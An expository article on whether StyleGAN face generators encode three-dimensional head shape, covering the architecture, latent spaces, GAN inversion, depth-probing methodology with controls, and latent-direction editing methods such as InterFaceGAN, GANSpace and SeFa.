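# Whether GANs encode the three-dimensional structure of faces, and how researchers test for it

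## How StyleGAN turns a latent code into a face

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them can produce new images resembling a collection of photographs. StyleGAN is a family of GANs that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA have published since 2018, best known for portraits of people who do not exist. It learns to make these portraits from flat photographs with no labels for three-dimensional shape. Yet someone who adjusts the right numbers inside a trained StyleGAN can turn a generated head to one side, move the light across it, or produce an image that looks like a map of its relief. The network may have learned an internal description of faces in three dimensions, or it may only have learned how flat pictures of faces vary, which might be enough to imitate a turning head over the range of angles that people usually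 photograph. Testing which explanation is right requires some knowledge of how the network works.

### Training on single photographs

GANs go back to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One network, the generator $G$, turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image. The other, the discriminator $D$, takes an image $x$ and outputs the probability that it came from the training photographs and not from the generator. Training alternates between the two: adjust the discriminator so that its probabilities get better, then adjust the generator so that they get worse. In symbols:

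$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

If the two networks could represent any function, this game would have a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image. Real networks do not reach this solution, and StyleGAN uses a slightly different loss, but training still pushes the generator toward the distribution of the training data. The generator never receives photographs as input, and its weights change only in response to the discriminator. If it has learned anything about the shape of heads, it did so because images with the wrong shape were easier to tell from photographs.

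The usual training set for faces is Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced together with the first StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. It holds 70,000 portraits from Flickr, and mirrored copies double that number. Training uses each picture separately, without depth measurements, camera positions, or labels marking two pictures as views of the same head. Xia and Xue (2023) point out in *A Survey on Deep Generative 3D-aware Image Synthesis* that frontal and near-frontal views dominate the set, so the discriminator has few profiles to learn from.

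Some human knowledge about faces did enter the process, though it concerns positions in a flat picture. Before training, face-alignment software cropped and aligned every portrait so that the eyes and mouth were in roughly the same place.

### One face, step by step

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) introduced StyleGAN2, the second version of StyleGAN. It generates a face from a latent code $z$, which is 512 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. A mapping network of eight fully connected layers converts $z$ into a second latent code, $w$, also of 512 numbers.

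In the 2018 paper, Karras and colleagues use an imaginary training set with no long-haired men to explain why StyleGAN converts $z$ into $w$. Every $z$ drawn from the bell curve must still produce a plausible face, so the space has no region for long-haired men, and the directions for "male" and "long hair" bend around the missing combination. Because $w$ doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, the mapping network can straighten these directions again. To test this, the researchers measured how well a flat plane through the latent space separates faces with an attribute from faces without it, across 40 attributes. A generator without a mapping network scored 9.88, and one with an eight-layer mapping network scored 3.79 (lower is better). The relatively straight directions in $w$ make it practical to edit a face by adding a fixed vector to its code.

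The synthesis network produces the image. It starts from a learned constant, a stack of 512 grids of 4×4 numbers that is the same for every face. Seventeen convolution layers follow, and the resolution doubles in stages from 4×4 to 1024×1024. Each channel in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that covers the whole image area. A convolution computes a new feature map by sliding a small grid of weights over all the old ones and adding up the results.

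The code $w$ enters at every layer. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) turns it into one scaling factor $s_i$ for each incoming channel $i$. If $k_{ijp}$ is the weight that links input channel $i$ to output channel $j$ at position $p$ of the small grid, the layer uses these adjusted weights:

$$k'_{ijp} = s_i \, k_{ijp}, \qquad k''_{ijp} = \frac{k'_{ijp}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,p} (k'_{ijp})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

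The first step, modulation, strengthens some channels and weakens others for this particular face. The second, demodulation, returns each output channel to a standard spread, so that one strongly amplified channel does not dominate later layers ($\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The first StyleGAN got the same effect by measuring and rescaling every feature map, which left droplet-like blobs in its images.

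Because $s_i$ is a single number for a whole feature map, the code $w$ cannot place the nose twenty pixels further left. It can only change the proportions in which each layer mixes its patterns, and the position of the nose results from that mixture. Karras and colleagues argue that this is why pose and lighting change coherently over the entire picture. That coherence could come from a three-dimensional description of the face or from a set of flat distortions that occur together in photographs, and the architecture alone does not determine which one training produces.

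After the convolutions, the network adds random noise pixel by pixel. This noise determines details such as where individual hairs fall, but changing it doesn't alter identity or pose. At each of the nine resolutions, a small extra layer converts the feature maps into a red, green and blue image. The generator enlarges these nine images to full size and sums them to produce the final image. The whole generator has about 30 million weights.

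The layers divide the work roughly by scale. In the first StyleGAN, the researchers generated two faces, A and B, and then a third from A's code with B's code substituted at some of the layers. With B's code at the 4×4 and 8×8 layers, the new face had B's pose, face shape, eyeglasses and general hairstyle, with A's colours, lighting and finer features. Substituting at 16×16 and 32×32 carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and from 64×64 upwards mainly the colour scheme and fine texture. The evidence here is a grid of example pictures, without measured head angles. Still, it gives a first idea of where to look: pose enters early, on grids far too coarse to draw an eye. (StyleGAN3, the next version, replaces the constant with wave patterns that $w$ can shift and rotate, as Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, describe.)

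"Early" here means near the generator's input, and "late" means near the finished image. Much of the literature instead speaks of "deeper" layers, an ambiguous term. It usually means later layers, but sometimes it means any layers inside the network, as opposed to the latent code or the output. The word is even more confusing when a second network is involved, because deep layers in one can correspond to early layers in the other. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), for example, describes an image-reading network whose deepest features supply the codes for the generator's first nine layers, while its shallow features supply the codes for the last four.

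### Three places to edit the same face

Because $w$ passes through the affine maps on its way to every layer, researchers can change it at several points. They have named three spaces after these points.

| Space | What one can set | Numbers per face at 1024×1024 | Typical edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | One code $w$, the same for all layers | 512 | Add a vector that makes the whole face older |
| W+ | A separate code for each of 18 layer inputs | 9,216 | Give the early layers another face's code and so its pose |
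| StyleSpace (S) | Every channel's scaling factor $s_i$ | 9,088 | Change one factor that governs a smile |

Any face sampled in the normal way can be represented in all three spaces, W, W+ and StyleSpace. Copying its $w$ eighteen times gives its W+ code, and passing those copies through the affine maps gives its StyleSpace code. The same picture can therefore be the starting point for a broad edit or a very narrow one. However, most combinations of the 9,088 scaling factors in StyleSpace correspond to no single $w$ and did not occur in training.

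Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) named StyleSpace in *StyleSpace Analysis*. They scored each space on disentanglement, the degree to which each number captures at most one attribute, with 1 as the maximum. The original $z$ scored 0.31, W scored 0.54 and StyleSpace scored 0.75. In a separate comparison on other images, W+ scored 0.54 and StyleSpace 0.63. Automatic classifiers judged the attributes, which included grey hair, lipstick and smiling but not head pose or depth. The scores therefore show that StyleSpace is convenient for editing, but not how it represents shape.

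Of the 9,088 factors, 3,040 act only on the small layers that output colour, and disturbing them changed colours without altering shape. Any factors that control geometry must therefore be among the other 6,048. Of these, 1,871 consistently affected one region of the picture, most often clothes or hair, and hardly any of the 1,871 were in the early layers. Wu and colleagues also looked for single factors that control a given attribute, and found at least one for 16 of 26 attributes. The ten attributes without one included high cheekbones and chubbiness, both of which involve facial shape.

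### From a photograph back to a code

Everything so far starts with a code and ends with an image. Editing a photograph of a real person requires the opposite, and the search for a code from which the generator reproduces a given image is called GAN inversion. For a photograph $x$ it amounts to

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \, \ell(G(z), x)$$

where $\ell$ measures how different two images are, pixel by pixel or through the features of an image-recognition network. The same formula applies with $w$, or a W+ or StyleSpace code, in place of $z$. One can solve it by optimisation, starting from some code (often that of the average face) and improving it in many small steps. Or one can train an encoder, a second network that outputs a code in one pass. Encoders are much faster but tend to lose details and sometimes the person's identity. Hybrid methods let an encoder make the first guess and then optimise.

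Inverting images into W works well for generated faces and badly for real ones. When Karras and colleagues inverted images that StyleGAN2 had generated, the reconstructions were almost perfect. Reconstructions of real photographs differed visibly from the originals, even though the photographs came from the training set. It seems that often no code in W reproduces a real face exactly.

W+ has eighteen times as many numbers as W, and Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, used it to reproduce real faces closely. With a generator trained only on human faces, they could also reproduce cats, dogs, paintings and cars. When they blended the codes of two such pictures, the contours of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. They conjectured that the early layers still make something like a face, and that the later layers paint over it until it is unrecognisable. If so, a close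 match in W+ is weak evidence that the generator has represented the thing in the photograph, because it may have made a different shape and matched only the pixels.

This also helps to explain why codes found for photographs are often harder to edit than sampled ones. In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways an inverted code can depart from W. Its eighteen vectors can differ from one another, and each can lie outside the range of the mapping network's outputs. Researchers use "W+" both for codes with only the first freedom and for codes with both, which makes some papers hard to compare. The direction for an edit such as "turn the head" was found among ordinary codes, and it may not have the same effect far from them.

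To check, they compared two encoders. One only had to reproduce the picture accurately, while the other also had to keep its codes close to W. In one test they sampled 5,000 codes, generated a face from each, and had both encoders recover the codes from the pictures. The first encoder's codes were an average distance of 364.51 from the true codes, and the second's were 57.67 away. So very different codes can produce nearly the same picture, and a good reproduction does not show that an encoder has found the code the generator would have used.

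The editing results showed the same pattern. The constrained encoder reproduced real faces somewhat less well, with a perceptual error of 0.23 against 0.17 for the other encoder. But when 87 people compared edited faces from the two, they picked the constrained encoder's as more realistic 85.67% of the time. Two automatic measures of image quality gave conflicting results on this comparison, so the finding rests on human judgement. The respondents were asked about realism, not about whether a turned head had kept its shape.

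Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off across the three spaces when they inverted photographs by optimisation. StyleSpace matched the photographs most closely, followed by W+ and then W, but edits looked most natural in W, followed by W+ and then StyleSpace. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that running the optimisation for longer likewise improves the match but makes the result less editable, probably because the code overfits the one image.

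Some methods get around the problem, but they can make the evidence harder to interpret. One popular method, pivotal tuning, finds an easily edited code and then adjusts the generator's weights until its output matches the photograph. This is sensible for editing, but researchers who want to learn what the original generator contained are then studying a slightly different network. Experiments on sampled faces avoid this issue. When an experiment uses real photographs, part of the result may come from the inversion method.

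### Depth, normals, albedo and morphable models

Research on the shape of generated faces often uses depth maps. A depth map is an image whose value at each pixel is the distance from the camera to the visible surface. In a frontal portrait, the value is smallest at the tip of the nose, larger at the cheeks and larger still at the ears. The back of the head has no value because the camera cannot see it. A depth map therefore contains less than a full three-dimensional model, and a network could in principle encode the depth map without the full model.

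A surface normal is the direction in which the surface faces at a pixel. The middle of the forehead faces the camera, while the side of the nose faces off to the side. Normals follow from depth. If $d(x,y)$ is the depth map and the camera is far away, the normal points along

$$\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial x}, \frac{\partial d}{\partial y}, 1\right)$$

with the third axis towards the camera. Where the depth increases to the right, as it does on the cheek at the right of the picture, the surface faces partly right. Adding the same distance to every pixel leaves the normals unchanged, so they describe relief and say nothing about how far away the face is.

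Albedo is the colour of a surface with the effect of lighting removed. It includes the red of the lips or the brown of an eyebrow, but not the shadow beside the nose. For a matt surface, the brightness of a pixel is roughly its albedo multiplied by $\max(0, n \cdot l)$, where $n$ is the normal and $l$ the direction of the light. A photograph records only the product, so a dark patch under the chin might be a beard in good light or bare skin in shadow. Working out which is called inverse rendering, and it requires assumptions about faces or lights. Relighting is interesting as evidence partly because moving a light correctly requires the normals in some form, or a good substitute for them.

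A morphable model (3DMM) is a statistical model of faces in three dimensions. Blanz and Vetter introduced the idea in 1999, and *3D Morphable Face Models* (Egger, Smith and colleagues, 2019) surveys the twenty years of work that followed. To build a morphable model, researchers scan many heads, align the scans point for point, and compute an average face and the main ways in which people differ from it. The model then represents any new face as the average plus a weighted sum of those differences. One weight might widen the jaw and another open the mouth, while separate angles turn the head. Because the three-dimensional shape is explicit and comes from measurement, a morphable model is useful for comparison with StyleGAN. But when researchers use one to control StyleGAN, some of the geometry in the result may have come from the scans.

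### Why StyleGAN, and where GANs stand now

Researchers studying how image generators work had practical reasons to choose StyleGAN. Its pictures were good enough to justify the effort, and NVIDIA released the code and trained networks. The design also gives researchers controls that earlier GANs lacked. The codes are compact, they enter at known layers, and the noise inputs keep most of the accidental detail separate from pose and identity. A researcher can change one number out of 9,088, hold everything else fixed and see how the face changes. The drawback is that a StyleGAN of this kind typically covers one category of object, and faces, all aligned and mostly frontal, are about the easiest category.

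*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) recounts that GANs were the state of the art in image generation for a long time. In the early 2020s, diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it over many steps, replaced them for general-purpose image generation. Research on GANs has continued in narrower areas, such as training on small collections of images, the subject of *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025). Another branch builds a three-dimensional scene and a virtual camera into the generator. In 2026, the ordinary StyleGAN is of interest mainly as an object of study, a network that makes a face in one pass from one short code and whose design includes no geometry of the head.

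## What would count as encoding three-dimensional structure

A generator can learn geometry in training even if none was built into its design. The claim that "StyleGAN represents the shape of faces" can mean several things, depending on what kind of description of shape the generator is said to contain and in what sense it contains it. An experiment that supports one meaning may be irrelevant to another.

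### Learned views, visible surfaces and whole heads

The weakest form of encoding that might count is a set of learned views. Such a generator would have patterns for frontal faces, for faces turned slightly to the left, and so on, with smooth transitions between them. It would turn a head by moving through these views, and no quantity inside it would correspond to distance from the camera.

The other two candidates come from the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of human vision, which dates from the 1970s. Marr proposed that the visual system describes a scene in stages. It begins with the edges and blobs of the flat (2D) image. It then uses these to derive a "2.5D sketch", which gives the orientation and rough distance of every visible surface relative to the viewer. The last stage is a 3D model, which describes an object's shape in coordinates fixed to the object.

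For a portrait, the 2.5D sketch amounts to a depth map and surface normals, so its values change whenever the head turns. In a 3D model, turning the head changes only a separate record of the pose. *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three Dimensional Shapes* (Marr and Nishihara, 1977) is about recognising objects, where a description that stays the same from every angle is a clear advantage. A generator only has to produce one picture from one angle, so a viewer-centred map might be all it needs, if it needs depth at all.

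Networks may well encode the viewer-centred map without the object-centred shape. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, call a network 3D aware if its features encode the visible surface and stay consistent across views of the same object. They tested ten large image models, four of which had learned from images without labels or captions. A probe could recover detailed depth maps and surface normals from the best models. But when the researchers used the features to match points between two photographs of the same object, the models did well for small changes of viewpoint and very poorly for large ones. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) warns that matching can be a biased way to compare different families of models.

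### A turn of 20 degrees

A small calculation shows how hard it is to tell the three candidates apart from the pictures alone. Let $x$ measure distance across the face and $z$ distance towards the camera, with the axis of rotation midway between the eyes. If the camera is far away, turning the head sideways by an angle $t$ (its yaw) leaves every point at the same height and moves it horizontally to

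$$x' = x\cos t + z\sin t$$

If a face has its eyes at $x=-3$ and $x=3$ with $z=0$, and the tip of its nose at $x=0$ with $z=3$, a turn of 20 degrees moves the eyes to about −2.82 and 2.82 and the nose to about 1.03. The nose, which was midway between the eyes, is now 1.79 from one and 3.85 from the other. On a flat face, where $z=0$ everywhere, the nose would stay at 0. Squeezing or sliding a flat picture also keeps the nose at the midpoint, so this shift (parallax) depends on depth.

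An object-centred shape can be used to predict the shift because it contains $x$ and $z$ for every point, and so can a depth map of the frontal view, which has the same values for the eyes and nose. They differ at the sides of the head. Suppose the cheeks reach $x=\pm 6$ at $z=-2$ and the ears reach $x=\pm 7$ at $z=-7$. After the turn, the far ear is at 4.18 and the far cheek at 4.95, so the cheek hides the ear. On the near side, the strip between cheek and ear widens from 1 to 2.65. A complete head shape covers that strip and the skin behind the ear, while a frontal depth map has few pixels for the strip and none for the skin behind the ear.

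One might expect learned views to fail here, since they contain no $z$. They need not. Ullman and Basri (1991), in *Recognition by Linear Combinations of Models*, proved that two flat views of an object are enough to compute others. If a point appears at $x_1$ in one stored view and at $x_2$ in a second view turned by $\alpha$, then after a turn of $\theta$ it appears at

$$x' = a x_1 + b x_2, \qquad a = \frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta)}{\sin\alpha}, \quad b = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\alpha}$$

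The weights $a$ and $b$ are the same for every point on the object, and the formula does not include depth. With stored views at 0 and 40 degrees, both weights for a 20-degree view are 0.532.

| | Stored view, 0° | Stored view, 40° | True position, 20° | Weighted sum | Plain average | Flat face, 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | ±3.00 | ±2.30 | ±2.82 | ±2.82 | ±2.65 | ±2.82 |
| Nose tip | 0 | 1.93 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0 |

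The weighted sum is exact. The plain average also puts the nose in the right proportion between the eyes, but makes the face about 6% too narrow. The formula also works for angles outside the range of the two stored views, as long as the same points remain visible. When turning the head hides some points and reveals others, the formula requires more stored views.

Two matched views do, however, contain depth in a sense, because anyone who knows the angle $\alpha$ between them can calculate the depth as $z = (x_2 - x_1\cos\alpha)/\sin\alpha$. Part of the disagreement about GANs is therefore about the form in which a network has this information, and whether to call that form three-dimensional.

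This trick may still be available to StyleGAN, even though it trains on separate photographs with nothing to mark two of them as the same person. *Linear Object Classes and Image Synthesis From a Single Example Image* (Vetter and Poggio, 1997) describes a way to turn a face from a single photograph by using views of other people. The method requires two pictures of each example face, one frontal and one turned. It expresses the positions of a new face's features in frontal view as a weighted sum of the positions in the frontal examples, then applies the same weights to the turned examples. In one demonstration, Vetter and Poggio turned a face by 22.5 degrees. However, the test face was a blend of two examples, which guaranteed that a weighted sum would fit, and they had no true turned view to compare with the result.

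The method is exact only if flattening the examples into pictures preserves every way their shapes differ. Vetter and Poggio illustrate this with a box, which looks like a rectangle from directly in front, so its depth is hidden. Faces can have the same problem. Two people's features could coincide from the front even though their noses stick out by 3 and 2 units. After a 20-degree turn, their noses should be at horizontal positions 1.03 and 0.68, but a method that uses only frontal positions would put both in the same place. Shading might distinguish the two faces. A useful test is therefore whether each generated face turns according to its own depth or that of an average face.

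StyleGAN isn't trained on paired examples either, so it would have to learn how frontal and turned faces correspond from the statistics of the whole training set. This seems feasible at moderate angles, because a turned face with a misplaced nose is easy to distinguish from a real photograph.

### From a convincing turn to a represented shape

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Do 2D GANs Know 3D Shape?*, begin with the observation that moving along a direction in latent space can turn a generated head. They use such turned images to recover three-dimensional shapes, and conclude that GANs trained on flat pictures capture "rich 3D knowledge". People often make a shorter argument, straight from the turning head to the conclusion. Written out, it has four premises:

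1. Changing the latent code makes the picture look like the same head from a new angle.
2. The picture changes as it would if a rigid head had turned.
3. Only a process that uses the depth of the face can produce that change.
4. The depth comes from the generator, and not from the method that finds or measures the turn.

Of these claims, the one about how the picture looks is the easiest to accept, at least at moderate angles. It is also the least informative, because most of the training photographs fall within that range, and a model that had only learned a series of two-dimensional views would do well there too.

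Checking whether a generated face turns rigidly requires measurement, because few viewers would notice that a face was 6% too narrow. For a rigid turn, Ullman and Basri's weights must satisfy $a^2+b^2+2ab\cos\alpha = 1$. The exact weights in the example do, but the plain average gives 0.88, which corresponds to a head that shrinks sideways as it turns. An experimenter can detect this sort of error by tracking points on the face, but probably not just by looking at the pictures.

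The claim that only depth can produce the change in a face's image as the head turns is false, because combinations of flat views can produce it exactly. The claim can be corrected by limiting it to large turns that hide or reveal surfaces and to faces with unusual relief, where such combinations work less well. Most demonstrations of turning heads involve neither.

In some experiments, the depth may come at least partly from a morphable model or from inverting a photograph, rather than from the generator.

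Even if all four premises hold for an experiment, "represents" in the conclusion could mean at least four things. Depth may be decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the numbers inside the generator. It may be easy to decode, for instance as a weighted sum of activations. The network may use it, so that the picture depends on those numbers in the way it should depend on depth. Or it may be possible to change depth on its own, say by lengthening the nose while pose and skin colour stay the same. Each claim can be made about either a viewer-centred map or an object-centred shape.

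Being able to decode depth from a GAN's latent code is, on its own, little evidence that the GAN encodes three-dimensional structure. The latent code determines the picture, and separately trained depth-estimation networks can produce a plausible depth map from a picture. Running the generator and then such a network would therefore decode depth from the code of any generator that makes convincing faces, even one that has learned only a collection of flat views.

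Ease of decoding is more interesting, though researchers disagree about how easy it must be. El Banani and colleagues used a fairly elaborate non-linear probe that reads several layers, because they saw no reason why a network should encode depth linearly or in a single layer. That is reasonable, but a more capable probe is also more able to learn to compute depth itself, even if the network doesn't encode it.

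To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and observe the effect. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained a linear depth probe on an image classifier, then removed the one direction in the classifier's internal values that the probe reads. The probe's error rose by between 49% and 165%, depending on the layer, whereas removing random directions made little difference at most layers. But this error measures only the probe's own reading, which naturally gets worse when its input is deleted. A new probe, trained after the deletion, might find the same information in other directions. According to the full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026), ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. For a generator, a better test is to measure how the change affects the generated image.

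A network can also encode information that can't be used to control its output. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) found where PixArt-α, a diffusion image generator, encodes the direction from which a camera views two objects. Erasing this information at one layer raised a probe's error at the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees, so later layers evidently depended on it. But when Ding set the direction to new values during image generation, to turn the view by 90 and 180 degrees, the view moved by at most 7 degrees. The edit instead changed the objects' material, the shadows and the floor's texture.

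### When the probe or the fitting method supplies the geometry

In Pan and colleagues' method, much of the geometry can come from outside the generator. The method starts by assuming that the object is an ellipsoid, which a separate image-parsing network helps to place over the face. It describes the object by a depth map, an albedo image, a viewpoint and a light direction, and a renderer combines these into a picture according to the rules of projection and shading. A further term in the fit favours smooth surfaces. These constraints ensure that the output is a fairly smooth surface with consistent lighting, whatever pictures the generator provides. The evidence about the generator therefore has to come from how the ellipsoid changes into a particular face.

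Such assumptions can be enough to recover the shape of a face without a GAN. Wu, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Probably Symmetric Deformable 3D Objects from Images*, assumed only that faces are roughly symmetric, which makes the mirror image of a photograph a kind of second view. Their network learned the shapes of human faces from single photographs, with no generator to provide views from other angles. A face shape recovered with a GAN is therefore weak evidence that the GAN encodes it, unless we know how well the same fitting method does without the GAN.

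Probes raise a similar problem, and some include a renderer of their own, as in the face-recognition experiments in *Revisiting Marr in Face* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The standard treatment comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's internal values. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The labels follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

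A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have learned almost any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about the language model. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

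*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike the real task, since the best strategy for them is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probe was applied to a language model with random weights. This accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly measure the probe's own ability. It seems best to treat low selectivity as a warning and give little weight to small differences.

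Probes on portraits can also mislead because software aligned all the training faces. A probe can get much of the depth right by learning one average face, with a nose in the middle and ears at the sides, without using any information from the generator. One way to control for this is to train a second probe with each face paired with the depth map of another face chosen at random. That probe can still learn the average, so the gap between the two probes' accuracy on new faces shows how much individual shape the first one recovered. *Refit the Probe* includes a similar control for simple sequence tasks. On a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while probes trained on the real labels reached almost 100%.

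Researchers can also compare a probe's error on a trained network with its error on an untrained one. On indoor scenes, Sanghavi's depth probe had an average error of about 0.88 metres with the trained classifier and about 1.07 metres with a network that had random weights. The untrained network still did better than a constant guess, probably because the lower part of an indoor photograph tends to show nearer things and the network's internal values include each patch's position. Training therefore reduced the error by about 20 centimetres. An untrained StyleGAN makes no faces to measure, but researchers could feed the same latent codes to a trained synthesis network and one with random weights, then train a probe to predict the depth of the trained network's faces from the untrained network's internal values.

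Experimenters can also separate depth from the cues that usually accompany it. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varies objects' apparent size and height in the picture independently of their distance, and also tests a probe with a grey or mismatched image in place of the real one. Ding kept two objects at fixed positions in the image while the camera moved, and compared probes on eight image models with a small network given only measurements of the objects' outlines and shadows. At camera positions like those in the probes' training data, the small network did as well as the probes. At positions farther from the training data, its error with plain spheres rose to 63 degrees, while the error of probes on seven of the eight models stayed between 6 and 8 degrees. With scanned household objects, the probes' advantage shrank, and for two of the models the error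 exceeded the 90 degrees expected from guessing. An equivalent test for faces would be to train a probe on nearly frontal heads and test it on profiles.

Finally, a good test includes tasks that the network should fail. If the procedure that extracts depth maps from a generator can just as easily make it swap the left and right halves of its images, success with depth is weak evidence that the generator encodes three-dimensional structure.

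Evidence that StyleGAN encodes the shape of faces is stronger the more of these tests it passes:

- Points on the face move by the amounts that a rigid turn predicts, according to measurements and not just to viewers.
- A single head shape fits all the views, including those where the turn hides an ear or uncovers the side of the head. A frontal depth map could pass the first test and fail this one.
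- The recovered shape is closer to the individual face than an average face would be.
- The result extends to angles beyond those used to find the edit or train the probe.
- The same method does clearly worse without the trained generator, and it can't extract arbitrary things from it. If scans, pose labels or inverted photographs went into the experiment, their contribution is known.
- Changing the supposed depth or pose inside the network changes the picture as predicted, and changes of similar size elsewhere do not.
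- Shape can change while pose, lighting and colour stay put, and the other way round.

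## Rotating and reshaping faces by changing the latent code

The usual way to turn a generated head is to add a fixed vector to its latent code. Xia and Xue write this kind of edit as

$$z' = z + \alpha n$$

where $n$ is a direction in latent space and $\alpha$ is the distance to move along it. The same formula works with $w$ in place of $z$. Methods differ in how they find $n$, and in how much information about faces they bring in from outside the generator.

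### A boundary between left-facing and right-facing codes

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, assume that for every yes-or-no attribute a flat boundary (a hyperplane) runs through latent space, with the "yes" faces on one side and the "no" faces on the other. Let $n$ be the boundary's normal, the vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The signed distance from the boundary to a code $z$ is then $n^\top z$, and Shen and colleagues expect the attribute's score $f$ to grow in proportion:

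$$f(G(z)) = \lambda \, n^\top z$$

If this holds, adding $\alpha n$ to the code raises the score by $\lambda\alpha$.

To find the boundary for pose, the researchers generated 500,000 faces. A separate network, trained on labelled photographs of celebrities, located the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth in each face, and the researchers computed the yaw from these five points. They then selected the 10,000 faces turned furthest to each side. They used 70% of these to train a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that fits the flat boundary with the widest gap between two groups. The only training data were the faces' latent codes and the labels "left" and "right".

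They first tried this on PGGAN, StyleGAN's predecessor. The boundaries for pose and four other attributes correctly classified over 95% of the held-out extreme faces and over 75% of the other 480,000 faces. In StyleGAN, $w$ separated the attributes much better than $z$ did.

Although the labels contained no angles, moving a code along the direction $n$ turned the head smoothly and even produced profiles, which are rare in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues call this strong evidence that a GAN learns interpretable attributes. That seems fair for pose, but the result is much weaker evidence about shape, because a generator that had learned only a set of views could also have such a direction.

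Moving a code along a straight line also works only within a limited range. Shen and colleagues calculate that fewer than one in a million random 512-number codes lie more than 5 units from any given boundary. Moving a code far outside that range produces a face that no longer looks like the same person.

### Directions from the codes and from the weights

Two other methods need no labels at all. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, draw many random $z$, convert them to $w$ with the mapping network, and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the results. PCA finds the direction along which the codes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, an edit is

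$$w' = w + Vx$$

where each number in $x$ works like a slider. Someone still has to move the sliders and give them names.

For StyleGAN2 faces, head rotation appeared among the first three components. Härkönen and colleagues also tested whether a few components determine most of the pose, using a generator of cat images. When they fixed the first eight coordinates and randomised the other 504, they got different cats in about the same pose. When they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, they got similar-looking cats in different poses. Eight random directions had no such effect. The evidence consists of grids of pictures, but the contrast is clear enough to suggest that pose occupies a small part of the latent space.

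Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, do not sample anything. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the affine maps through which the code enters the layers. If such a map computes $y = Aw + b$, then adding $\alpha n$ to $w$ changes $y$ by $\alpha A n$, whatever the face. Shen and Zhou look for the directions that change $y$ most:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{n^\top n = 1} \|An\|^2$$

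Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint on length, gives

$$A^\top A \, n = \lambda n$$

so the solutions are eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, and those with the largest eigenvalues come first. To cover several layers at once, one stacks their matrices. The calculation takes less than a second, after which a person again has to look at the pictures to find out which direction turns the head.

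*OptGAN* (2022) points out that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, while GANSpace is PCA on the codes. GANSpace ranks directions by how much sampled codes vary along them, and SeFa ranks them by how strongly the layers respond, so a direction can rank high in one method and low in the other. In Shen and Zhou's comparison on StyleGAN faces, SeFa changed the intended attribute more than GANSpace did (a score of 0.38 against 0.33), and users preferred SeFa's edits 59% of the time.

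Pose ranks near the top of both lists even though no one specified it, so the labels in InterFaceGAN evidently didn't create the pose direction. But both methods rank directions by size, and turning a head changes a portrait a great deal, so pose would probably rank high however the generator produces it.

Xia and Xue describe a third option, from Jahanian, Chai and Isola, who make their own targets by shifting or cropping generated images, or by applying a perspective transformation to imitate rotation. They then search for the direction $n$ that brings $G(z+\alpha n)$ closest to the altered image. Warping a flat image adds no parallax, so if the resulting edit shows parallax, it must have come from the generator.

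### What else changes when the head turns

A pose direction is only useful as evidence about pose if the rest of the face stays put. Under InterFaceGAN's linear assumption, the scores of two attributes vary independently only if their normals $n_1$ and $n_2$ are at right angles. If they aren't, one can remove the overlap:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\, n_2$$

Because $n_1'$ is perpendicular to $n_2$, moving along $n_1'$ doesn't change the second score. Shen and colleagues use this, for example, to make faces look older without also making them look more masculine. In $w$, the normals are already almost perpendicular, so the correction does very little.

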